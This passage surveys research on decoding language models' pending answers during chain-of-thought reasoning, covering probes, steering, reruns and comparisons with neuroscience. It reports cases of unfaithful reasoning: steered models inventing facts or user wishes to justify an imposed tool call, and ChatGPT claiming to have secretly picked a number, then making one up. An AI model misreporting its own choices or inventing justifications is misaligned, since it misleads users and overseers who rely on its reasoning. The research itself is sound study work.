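Scalena and colleagues trained a probe on maths traces to detect when the model had reached its final answer. The quicker version of their method stopped the reasoning at the first sentence where the probe detected this, and the slower version required five such sentences in a row. The probe did better than stopping after a fixed fraction of the reasoning. It also worked on other kinds of problem without further training, but less well on logic puzzles, where it saved only 6% of the tokens and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. Boppana and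 colleagues stopped the reasoning once their probe's confidence reached 95% on recall questions or 80% on science questions, and used the probe's prediction as the answer.

Early exit could in principle also improve accuracy, by stopping a model before it abandons a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues calculated that stopping each trace at the best place, chosen with perfect knowledge of the correct answers, would have raised accuracy on maths problems by 1.8 percentage points in the 1.5B model and 2.5 in a 7B model. None of the practical stopping rules they tried improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

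## Testing whether a decoded answer in a language model is a decision

A probe can often predict a model's final answer long before the model writes it, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model has decided. The hidden state also contains information the model needs to write its next word and features of the question that make one answer likely, and the probe may be using those instead. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by having probes predict a second thing, and by changing hidden states to see whether the answer changes.

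### The next word and the final answer

When a model weighs several options in its chain of thought, it writes their names. Just before it writes a name such as "Ruth", its hidden state has to contain the information needed to produce it. A probe at that point might output "Ruth" even if the model is about to reject that option.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used synthetic puzzles to test whether a decoded answer is a decision. Every candidate appeared in the puzzle once and in the same role, so no surface feature marked the right one. The researchers used only puzzles in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one and went on to answer correctly. At the token just before the first wrong name, they trained two probes of the same type, one to predict that name and the other to predict the final answer, so the two probes always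 had different targets.

| Model | Next name (guessing) | Final answer (guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

Guessing is slightly more accurate for the next name because the right candidate is never a possibility there. The probes could hardly detect the final answer. In Qwen's concluding lines, accuracy for the final answer was 18% sixteen tokens before the model wrote it, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. If the researchers had tested only the last of these positions, they might have thought they had found a decision.

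A low score could also mean that the probe was not sensitive enough. To check, Han and colleagues added a vector representing the correct candidate to Qwen's hidden states and retrained the probe. Accuracy rose to 97.5% with the vector at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength and 24.9% at a thirtieth. The probe would therefore have picked up a fairly weak signal of this kind, though the model might encode its pending answer in some other way.

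The researchers then got the opposite result from Qwen3-8B, with thinking enabled, on multiple-choice knowledge questions. They tested an attention probe like Boppana and colleagues' wherever the next option the model would mention differed from its final answer. Accuracy for the final answer was 63 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common letter, compared with 23 points for the next option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12%. It was also 73% accurate before the model had mentioned its final answer, so it was not just copying that letter from the text.

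Han and colleagues cannot say what reversed the result, because the model, the task, the positions and the probe all changed at once. They tried to test two models on both tasks, but the next-name probes did not train reliably on the puzzles under the new procedure, so they had no valid comparison. In an exploratory run on the knowledge questions, the final answer was also easier to decode than the next option in Qwen3.5-4B. Since the same model produced both patterns, the choice of model probably does not fully explain the reversal. The tasks may matter more. Llama did no better than chance on the puzzles without reasoning, so it probably had no answer to decode at first, whereas the answer to a factual question may be available as soon as a model has processed the question.

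### Answers decoded before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried to decode a model's answer before it had written any reasoning. They gave five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, four kinds of yes-or-no question. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the hidden state at the colon. They averaged these states over questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting probe scored each new question by how closely its hidden state lined up with this difference. They randomised which of the options A and B meant "yes", so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

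They measured success by the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random question the model answers "yes" higher than a random one it answers "no" (0.5 for a useless probe). Shadlen and Newsome scored neurons the same way. The last column below shows the five models' average gain in accuracy from writing out their reasoning.

| Question | AUC, lowest to highest model | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
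| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point |
| Is this action socially acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | none |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points |
| Does this follow from the stated order? | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points |

The answer was easiest to decode on tasks where reasoning made little difference, which suggests that the models had already worked it out while processing the question. But the relationship is loose. Reasoning helped almost as much with sports as with logical deduction, yet the sports answers were much easier to decode. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained more from reasoning than any other model (24 points) and also had the highest AUC.

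The probes seem to have detected the models' own answers, not just the correct answers. Qwen 2.5 7B got 13% of the anachronism questions wrong, so a probe that detected only the correct answers would have had an AUC of roughly 0.87, whereas the actual AUC was 1.00.

Even so, the models had not committed to these answers in the sense used for monkeys. Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the answer. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of answers changed. They then substituted a slightly altered version of the model's own reasoning that implied the opposite answer. This changed 52 to 78% of answers to the anachronism questions, more than on any other task, even though these answers were among the easiest to decode in advance.

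### Solved questions, prompts and defaults

An answer can be decodable early because the model has already solved the question. One of the anachronism questions describes a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. The model may well have a definite answer before it starts reasoning, in which case there is little deliberation left to decode.

In other cases, the prompt may reveal the answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model would call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Linear probes on the hidden state just before the first reasoning token distinguished the two outcomes with an AUC above 0.90 for two models on two benchmarks. The AUC dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was almost perfect by the end. Predictions made before and after the reasoning agreed more than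 80% of the time.

But some prompts in these benchmarks offered no tools, or only tools that did not fit the request. A probe could do well on these prompts by detecting whether a suitable tool was available rather than what the model had decided. The decision usually depends on whether there is a suitable tool, so the two are hard to separate without cases where the model calls a tool it should not, or fails to call one it needs.

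A third possibility is that the decoded answer is a default that the model later abandons. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo examined hidden states from 22 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 runs that recommended walking and for five of the six that recommended driving. On unrelated prompts, it answered "walk" 17% of the time.

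The oracle therefore seems to have detected a leaning toward walking that came from the question and did not indicate what the model would recommend in a given run. The sample is small, and the oracle's accuracy depended heavily on how it was asked. When Jo included the tokens that stated the recommendation to walk, the oracle identified it in 11 of 16 runs if asked to choose between "walk" and "drive", but in only two if asked what answer the model would give.

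### Steering the answer

Steering tests whether a decoded direction affects the answer. Cox and colleagues added their "yes" minus "no" vector, w, to the hidden state h at one layer:

h′ = h + αw

A positive α should push the model toward "yes" and a negative α toward "no". The researchers tested this on questions the model had originally answered correctly, applying the vector to each token after the prompt. In one case, the model had correctly rejected an implausible sentence about Lionel Messi. With steering, it stated that Messi was a basketball player and accepted the sentence.

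Any large enough disturbance can change an answer, so the researchers also tried random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. These changed fewer answers than w did for every model and task. In some cases they still changed about half, as expected if a damaged model guesses between two options, so a 50% flip rate is weak evidence by itself. The difference between w and the random vectors was clearest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because random vectors affected these larger models less.

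Strong steering also damaged the reasoning. As α increased, more responses contained no readable answer, and the researchers had to cut most of the tests short. They used another language model to classify the reasoning behind answers that had flipped. In a random sample of 200:

- 47 responses gave false premises that supported the new answer, as in the Messi example.
- 40 gave true premises that did not support it.
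- 108 had both faults, with false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them.
- The classifier judged five to be sound, although all the answers were wrong.

The first group is the best evidence that steering changed the answer without simply damaging the model, because the reasoning in that group stayed coherent. But more than half the sample had both faults, so general damage may have caused many of the flipped answers.

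The steering may also have pushed the model directly toward the word "yes" or "no" without changing any earlier decision, because Cox and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model wrote its final answer. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the model reaches the answer. When they tried the method on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, the probe's AUC for anachronisms was above 0.9, but steering along the probe direction changed barely more answers than a random vector did. This model may rely more on the reasoning it writes out, or this kind of steering may not suit it.

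### Steering a tool call

Esakkiraja and colleagues built their vector in a similar way, from the average hidden states before runs with and without a tool call. They report flip rates of 7 to 79%, depending on the model and benchmark. Each figure below comes from 100 cases with the strongest steering they used.

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
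| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers used a vector of similar size that separated true from false statements in logic problems. It flipped no decisions, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. But they too applied the steering both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote its response, so the experiment shows that the direction can influence a tool call, but not that the model had decided before it started reasoning.

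The text generated under steering often contained a justification for the new decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the response explained that the model could not play music. With steering, the reasoning included the same problem but concluded that the right response was to set the volume to 100. Two language models classified how steering had changed each response, and their categories matched for 58 of the tool calls induced in Qwen on When2Call. In 53 of these, the reasoning contained invented facts, settings or wishes that the user had not expressed. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it.

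Steering could also change the reasoning without changing the decision. When steering failed to stop Qwen from making a tool call on the same benchmark, its average reasoning length grew from 208 tokens to 477, and much of the extra text was hedging and repeated checking. These results show that a model can produce a plausible argument for a choice the researchers imposed on it, but not how often its ordinary reasoning is this kind of justification.

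### Reports of a choice that did not exist

Asking a model what it decided earlier also does not establish whether it had already decided, because it might make the choice only when it reports it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report as proof of an earlier choice.

Shkolnikov showed two models ten numbered options and instructed them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". He wrote the reply into the transcript himself, so the text was the same in every run. When he then asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten. A language model's hidden states depend only on the text so far, so they were identical in every run until he asked, and the model could not have secretly chosen different options in different runs.

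In another condition, the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8. When asked, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, so they could keep to a choice once it was in the text. Without a stated choice, their answers changed depending on when in the game he asked, which an observer might mistake for changes of mind. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary use. ChatGPT said it had picked a number in all five games. When asked to reveal it, ChatGPT made one up in four games and said it had forgotten in the fifth.

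A forced answer has a similar weakness, because the phrase used to force it changes the model's hidden state before the model answers. Repeated runs, like Zhou and colleagues' continuations, are more informative. If a model answers "yes" in seven out of ten runs from the same text, no probe at that point can be right more than 70% of the time on that question, because the answer depends on tokens sampled later. If the decision is settled, nearly all the runs should end in the same answer.

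### Controls for a claim of decoded deliberation

The first control is a text-only baseline, a classifier that is given the same text as the model but none of the model's hidden states. It serves the same purpose as the predictions from earlier choices in experiments on people and monkeys. Neither Cox and colleagues nor Esakkiraja and colleagues reports one, so it is unclear how much their probes add to what can be predicted from the question alone.

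The advantage of probing hidden states over using the text alone varies with what researchers predict. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe was only 2.4 percentage points better than the best text baseline at predicting whether an answer would be correct. It beat a word-based classifier by 7.4 points at predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used the first step of a maths solution to predict whether the solution would be wrong. Their probe had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the words of that step.

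A weak baseline makes a probe look better than it is. Yuan and colleagues' baseline classifier received only the first step, whereas the hidden state also reflected the problem, including its difficulty. They partly addressed this by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem, and the wrong ones still tended to get higher error scores. Another option is to use questions with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested 220 of these and found that probes correctly identified the kind of capability required 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three text-based classifiers.

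A second target helps show what the probe has detected. Han and colleagues used the next name as their second target. For tool calls, the obvious one is whether the model needs the tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trains one probe for that and another for whether the model calls the tool. The most useful cases are those where the model needs a tool but doesn't call it, or calls one it doesn't need. They separate the call from the need, just as error trials separate a monkey's choice from the motion on the screen.

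The probe should also work on prompts from outside its benchmark, because held-out questions from the same benchmark share its format and often its wording. Zhang and colleagues' decoder did much worse on a reworded question, though the hidden states still contained the information. Poor transfer may therefore mean only that the model represents the information differently.

Finally, researchers need to check that an intervention is strong enough to work but not so strong that it breaks the model. Han and colleagues tried steering the model just as it was about to write its answer, when success should have been easiest. None of 400 answers changed, so they drew no conclusion from steering at earlier points. They then replaced the whole hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model wrote the second name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed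 in only 0.5% of cases. This exploratory test suggests that researchers can change which candidate the model mentions next without changing its conclusion.

When Yuan and colleagues blended hidden states from correct solutions into new attempts in equal parts, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 65% to zero. They conclude that the error signal is diagnostic and not causal. But the blending made the output incoherent, so this result is weak evidence about what the signal normally does. Their gentler steering changed accuracy by only a few points, which is better evidence for their view.

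Arithmetic allows a more exact test, because researchers can calculate what a successful intervention should do. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports that probes could decode whether a model needed to carry a 1 in an addition problem. The researchers then swapped parts of the hidden states between problems with opposite carries, which should have changed a specific digit of the sum. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted sum 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. Replacing all the activations at one layer for the eight tokens before the calculation never produced it. The carry may be spread across more of the network, or the researchers may have intervened in the wrong place.

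Researchers can match the strength of steering to how much the hidden state normally differs between the two outcomes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests whether steering still works at that strength, and compares the steering vector with others of the same length. To support a claim that the model decided early, the steering should also stop before the model begins its answer. If the answer still changes, the effect must have passed through the reasoning or through hidden states that the model carried forward.

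## Which methods transfer from brains to neural networks

Each method for studying decisions in the brain depends on an assumption about the animal, and it transfers to a neural network only if the same assumption is true of the network. Only some of these assumptions are true of ordinary language models.

| Method | Assumption | Evidence so far in networks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction-time models | The response comes when the evidence reaches a bound | Reasoning length depends more on the amount of material than on the strength of the evidence | Poor fit for ordinary reasoning; suits systems with a built-in stopping rule |
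| Evidence-weighting regression | Researchers know when each piece of evidence arrived | Clear results in seven models | Transfers directly |
| Averaging over trials | Events happen at similar times on every trial | Averages hide sudden changes, as they do in neurons | Rarely needed |
| Linear decoders | A weighted sum of the activity gives the pending choice | Often accurate, but may detect the next word or a feature of the prompt | Transfers with extra controls |
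| Interrupting to check a decoder | A forced choice shows the current preference | Further reasoning often changes the forced answer | Transfers, and reruns make it more powerful |
| Models of the hidden trajectory | The variable's current value determines how it tends to move next | Few direct tests | Doubtful for ordinary language models; better for recurrent networks |
| Stimulation and silencing | Changing one signal leaves the rest working normally | Steering changes some answers, but strong steering damages the reasoning | Transfers with the same problems of interpretation |

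### Reasoning length and reaction time

Drift-diffusion and race models assume that the evidence determines when the response comes. A language model stops reasoning when it writes a marker that ends the chain of thought, and it does not necessarily write that marker as soon as it has enough evidence. Datta and colleagues found that models kept writing for hundreds of tokens after their answers had settled. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes two competition maths problems on which a model found the correct answer, moved away from it and ran out of tokens without answering.

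Reasoning length does resemble reaction time in that both tend to increase with difficulty. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that, in a test of choosing the best explanation, GPT-OSS-120B wrote more on the items that took people longer, even after controlling for item length, which had a correlation of 0.67 with people's reaction times. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports a similar pattern for content moderation decisions. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match in tasks with made-up words, and *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the reasoning budget of two GPT-OSS models did not change how closely their reasoning length followed people's reaction times.

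Even a strong correlation would not show that models stop at a bound, because any system that does more work on harder problems would produce that correlation. A better test varies the strength of the evidence separately from the amount of material. *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) did this with seven models of 4 to 276 billion parameters, each using at most 12 billion per token.

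The models saw one letter per turn of a conversation and had to say which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard condition had 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. The researchers borrowed the term coherence for the difference between the two counts divided by the number of target letters, which is 0.10 here. They varied the coherence from 0.05 to 0.20 and the length from 20 to 60 letters, and in one condition they made about a fifth of the letters distractors. After every letter but the last, they inserted "WAIT" as the model's reply. At the last letter, they used the same conversation to get one answer immediately and another after the model had reasoned for up to 4,096 tokens.

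An observer who checked the letters one by one and stopped when the evidence reached a bound would finish sooner at higher coherence, and any letters after that point would make no difference. In the experiment, reasoning length fell only modestly as coherence rose. In every model, it grew markedly with the number of letters, even though the longer sequences had larger differences between the counts (6 for 60 letters, compared with 2 for 20).

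Reasoning length in this task therefore measures how much material the model goes through again. However, models had little reason to stop early, because they were instructed to count every letter. In another version, without reasoning, models could answer after any letter, but they still saw all 20 letters in about 88% of games. There was no penalty for waiting in that version. A fairer test would penalize each extra letter and check whether models answer sooner when one target is clearly ahead.

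### How much each piece of evidence counts

Xue and colleagues also measured how much each letter influenced the answer, with a type of regression that neuroscientists use when they know the timing of the evidence:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + error

Here x₁ is +1 if the first letter was target A, −1 if it was target B and 0 if it was a distractor. The outcome y is the log odds of answering A instead of B after the last letter, and b is any general preference for A. The weight w₁ is how much an A in first position raises those log odds. Correct counting gives every position the same weight.

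Suppose a model receives the letters A, A, A, B. If each position has a weight of 0.5, the log odds of answering A are 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is a 73% chance. If the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, which have the same total, the log odds are 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 − 1.6 = −1.2. The chance of answering A falls to 23% because the last letter outweighs the other three.

This method transfers directly because researchers control exactly what a model sees and when. It also needs fewer trials with a language model, because researchers can read the model's log odds on every trial, whereas a monkey's choice is only left or right. Xue and colleagues estimated 40 weights from at most 200 sequences per model, with a penalty on large weights to limit the effect of noise.

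When the model answered without reasoning, the last few letters had the most weight, the first had a little extra and most of the middle had almost none. The researchers scored each answer by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct letter, so lower is better. Always giving both letters 50% would score 0.69. Without reasoning, the model's average score was worse than this in all but the two conditions with the highest coherence. It could still have been right more often than not, because confident mistakes raise the score sharply. For example, a model that is always 90% confident but right 60% of the time would score 0.98.

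After reasoning, the weights were nearly equal and the scores were better at every length and coherence. The researchers then examined attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next computation. At the final answer, attention to the original letters was still concentrated on the first and last ones. In the reasoning they inspected, the models had usually gone through the letters again and written down running counts, and the final answer drew partly on those counts.

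The researchers infer that reasoning constructs a count that the direct answers lack. They acknowledge that the hidden states might already have contained a count, and reasoning may only have made it easier to use. A linear probe after each letter could help settle this.

The regression also cannot show why a piece of evidence had little influence. The result is the same whether a model gives an early letter half weight and retains it fully, or gives it full weight and then loses half. Experiments on animals have the same ambiguity.

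Over ten games in one conversation, with feedback after each, the last letter gained influence, and the weights did not become more even. The models also became more confident while assigning less probability to the correct answer.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes how the weight on evidence changes over time with a single number, β. People and models pressed four buttons between 2 and 15 times in total. One button showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player then had to identify the one that favoured red. When β is positive, evidence from k rounds earlier counts e^(−βk) times as much as the latest evidence, so with β at 0.2, evidence from ten rounds earlier counts 14% as much. A β of 0 means all evidence counts equally, and a negative β means early evidence counts more.

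More reasoning generally moved β closer to zero in the eight models tested at two levels of effort. It reduced the accuracy lost through poor use of the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the loss from poor choice of buttons by only 3.0. With more reasoning, the models still lost an average of 2.9 points through poor use of evidence and 5.1 through poor choice of buttons. People showed the opposite pattern, losing 5.8 and 1.5 points. A model can therefore weigh evidence almost evenly and still differ from people in where it loses accuracy.

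### Rerunning a model from the same state

A decoder with fixed weights kept working for much of a decision in LIP, but probes for language models may be less general. Guiomar and colleagues trained probes on gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort. The probes predicted the chosen button well at the level they were trained on, with R² above 0.8, but failed almost completely at the other. The probes also used the last few tokens before each choice, so they may have detected the word the model was about to write.

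Peixoto and colleagues checked their decoder by interrupting monkeys while they were deciding. Language models allow a stronger test, because researchers can restart a model from the same state by copying its text.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a readout gives δ = 2 in favour of "yes" partway through a model's reasoning. Researchers copy the text so far 100 times and have the model continue each copy separately, with its own random sampling of words. If the readout is calibrated for the final answer, about 88 copies should end in "yes", though the number would usually vary between 82 and 94 by chance.

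Neuroscientists cannot rerun an animal from the same state, so they have to pool different trials with the same log odds, which cannot separate wavering from an imprecise decoder. Reruns can separate them in a model:

| | Reruns from each state with δ = 2 | All states pooled |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is still open | About 88 of 100 end in "yes" from every state | 88% |
| The answer is settled, but the readout is imprecise | All 100 end in "yes" from 88% of states, and none from the rest | 88% |

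If δ comes directly from the model's probabilities, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, about 88 of the 100 copies would by definition answer "yes" when forced to answer immediately. Letting them continue is a real test, because further reasoning can correct a mistake or introduce one.

A model's answer can still change after it appears to have settled. *VERS* (2026) asked a model for its answer at every paragraph break and treated the answer as settled once four in a row agreed, which took a median of about 540 tokens. Of these settled answers, 39.5% were correct. When the model kept reasoning from the same text, about 53% of its final answers were correct, so at least 13 to 14% of the settled answers must have changed. In *CALM* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model was correct on 46.0% of olympiad problems when it first gave the same answer twice in a row, and on 56.4% if it continued.

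Zhou and colleagues' reruns started from correct forced answers, so continuing could only lower accuracy. The other two experiments included wrong answers that the model could still correct.

How researchers force an answer also affects the result. In *VERS*, the model was correct 49.4% of the time when it had to end its reasoning but could write its answer freely, compared with 39.5% for the settled answers. It may have kept reasoning in its answer. *OS-Pruner* (2026) describes models doing this when researchers cut their reasoning very short, though gpt-oss-20b gave only the answer when instructed to. Even a very short forced answer involves extra computation. Boppana and colleagues point out that the model can combine information from all its layers over several tokens before it answers, which a probe on one layer cannot do.

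Reruns take a lot of compute, but researchers have begun to use them routinely. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) restarts a model from part of its reasoning and checks whether it reaches the same answer. Correct and wrong answers recur at different rates, which helps in choosing between them. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) uses reruns to train a second model to estimate from a single run how consistent further runs would be.

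Reruns also help with interventions, because researchers can repeat an intervention from the same state. A language model's weights do not change during such an experiment, so the model cannot learn to compensate across runs, as monkeys can when researchers silence LIP. Within a run, however, the model may recover the information the intervention removed by going back to the text.

### Where the noise enters

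In the trajectory models fitted to neurons, researchers cannot observe the random changes in the hidden variable, x. In an ordinary language model, the text so far determines the hidden states and the probability of each possible next token. The randomness comes from sampling one of those tokens, which then becomes part of the input for later ones. Each random event is therefore visible in the text, so researchers can calculate the path of δ without considering every path it might have taken.

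The assumption that x determines what tends to happen next is harder to justify. In drift diffusion, two trials with the same x and the same incoming evidence have the same prospects. But suppose two runs of a language model both have log odds of 0.5, and one has written a correct subtotal that it has not yet used, while the other has written a wrong one. The model can attend to the subtotal hundreds of tokens later, so the two runs have different prospects despite the same x.

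A ramp or a step might still describe how δ changes, but a good fit would not show that the network works like an accumulator. A model with more variables might predict the changes better, though researchers would first have to show which features of the text to include.

Some trajectory analyses do not use a decision variable. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) measures how much the hidden states change from one token to the next, giving more weight to layers where each token's representation changes most. In reasoning models, the changes tended to be larger in correct solutions than in wrong ones, especially in maths and science. This measure may help predict whether an answer is right, but it does not show which answer the model favours.

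### Recurrent networks and the comparison with cortex

A recurrent network is a closer match for the trajectory models. It has one internal state, which it updates at each step from the previous state and the new input. In 2013 Valerio Mante, David Sussillo, Krishna Shenoy and William Newsome trained such a network on a task they had given to monkeys. The task used moving dots that varied in direction and colour, and a cue indicated which feature to judge. The network's activity resembled activity in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. Both still carried information about the irrelevant feature, which suggested that the circuit selected the relevant evidence while accumulating it, rather than blocking the rest beforehand.

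Researchers now train many kinds of neural networks on decision tasks. They can inspect every connection in a network and test whether a method recovers the rule the network uses. But a trained network shows only one way of solving a task, and an animal may solve it differently.

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026), a single-author preprint first posted in August, compared brain recordings with five transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It used a linear model of how activity changes from one step to the next:

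next state = A × current state + B × input + noise

In rat orbitofrontal cortex, the input explained about 10% of the variance in the next state, and the current state explained another 73%. In the five transformers, the input explained 48 to 56%, and the current state explained another 26 to 33%. The preprint concludes that cortical activity came mostly from its own dynamics, whereas transformer activity depended more on the input.

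The result depends heavily on how the researcher describes the input. Two numbers about the task described the rats' input, while eight numbers summarising the words described the transformers'. In a check on two of the transformers, using only two numbers lowered the input's share to about 20% and changed their classification to match the rats'. When eight numbers were used for both the rats and the transformers, the original difference returned. But as the preprint notes, eight numbers about a reward offer do not contain the same information as eight about a passage of text.

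The preprint also looked for a change at the moment of commitment. In rats judging clicks, neural activity became slightly more persistent, meaning disturbances faded more slowly. This fits Luo and colleagues' earlier analysis of the same recordings. The language models showed no clear change, but the measurements were too imprecise to detect or rule out one as small as that in the rats. The models also gave short answers, so the result is weak evidence about long reasoning.

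A separate experiment compared architectures more fairly by training three recurrent and three feedforward network types on the same clicks task to almost equal accuracy. When the task included a delay before the response, all three recurrent types showed a larger rise in persistence at commitment than any feedforward type. With three types on each side, that ordering has a 1 in 20 chance of arising at random. Without the delay, only one recurrent type exceeded the best feedforward type. The measure may therefore help distinguish architectures, but it does not establish why cortex and language models differ.

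### Models that reason without writing words

Some language models do their intermediate reasoning in hidden vectors instead of text. Coconut feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input, while CODI trains a model to compress written reasoning into a few hidden steps. These models' hidden-state trajectories are closer to those in cortex because no sampled word comes between steps.

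Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied both methods in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, using models with up to 4 billion parameters and six hidden steps. In several models, replacing one step with zeros changed 10 to 20% or more of the answers to school maths problems, but mostly less than 10% of the answers to commonsense questions. Zeros are an unusual input, so some of these changes may come from general disruption.

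The researchers also examined when the models committed to an answer. They used yes-or-no questions that got both answers across repeated runs, and measured the support for the less favoured answer at each step. When they calculated the probability of each answer in a fixed template, one answer dominated from early on. A different readout of the same hidden states showed considerable support for both answers until the last step. The apparent time of commitment therefore depends on the readout, even when no words come between the steps.

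Looped language models, which pass each token through the same layers several times before writing the next one, offer another kind of trajectory. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) calculates the probability of every possible next token after each pass. Researchers could use these probabilities to follow the choice of a single word, but a longer decision would span many words.

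Diffusion language models start with a blank stretch of text and predict all the missing words at once, rather than writing from left to right. They then keep some predictions and redo the others over many steps. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems that it eventually solved. By the halfway point, the correct answer had appeared as the top prediction on 24.2% of problems when the model kept its most confident words, and on 97.2% when it chose at random which words to redo.

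These percentages may overstate how early the model settles, because they count the first appearance of the correct answer even if the prediction later changes. The two conditions also differed in how much text the model worked on at a time, so how words were chosen for redoing may not explain the whole gap.

The same researchers built a stopping rule called Prophet, which takes the gap between the scores of the two leading candidates for each word of the answer and averages these gaps. Once the average is large enough, the model fills in all the remaining words. The required gap shrinks in two stages as the process continues, much like a collapsing bound. Reaction-time models should suit this system better than they suit ordinary reasoning, because its designers tied the stopping time to the model's confidence.

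Stopping earlier can also improve the answers. *Beyond Surface Reasoning* (2025) reports that a diffusion model became less accurate when it revised its text too many times. With a limit of 1,024 steps, stopping once the words were stable raised accuracy from 44.3% to 46.9%.

### Thresholds, clocks and choices without a list

A language model has no clear counterpart to the motor threshold at which a monkey's eyes move and its choice becomes final. It can write "the answer is 12" and correct itself in the next sentence. The end of the response is final, but it may come long after the answer has settled. When a model acts as an agent, sending an email or making a purchase is a closer counterpart, since the agent may be unable to undo it.

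Rates and delays fitted to monkey data also have no direct translation into tokens, because language models have no counterpart to continuous time. A leak of 10% per 100 milliseconds has a clear meaning for a neuron, but 100 tokens might contain a decisive calculation or a restatement of the question. The time a model takes in seconds depends on the hardware. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* calls the number of tokens a coarse measure of computation and suggests that the depth of processing for each token may be a better one.

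Neither field can yet decode an open-ended choice without a list of options. Log odds compare named alternatives, and a decoder learns from examples of each one. Li, Bai and colleagues left maths problems out of their analysis of commitment because repeated runs produced too many different answers. Forcing an answer removes the need for a list when the answer is short, but it is less useful for a plan or an essay, where two differently worded versions may represent the same choice. Researchers could sample many continuations and group the similar ones, but the result would depend on what they count as similar.

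Hidden states also seem to contain limited information about how an open-ended response will develop. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested predictions up to eight tokens ahead during reasoning and found that the hidden states gave little indication of how the reasoning would continue.

A decoder may find an unchosen alternative that the model never considered. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that the hidden state might represent the situation in enough detail for the decoder to work out the alternative itself. In a board game, for example, a decoder given an accurate representation of the position could learn which moves are legal, whether or not the model compared them. To show that the model weighed a particular move, researchers would need evidence that information about that move affected its choice.
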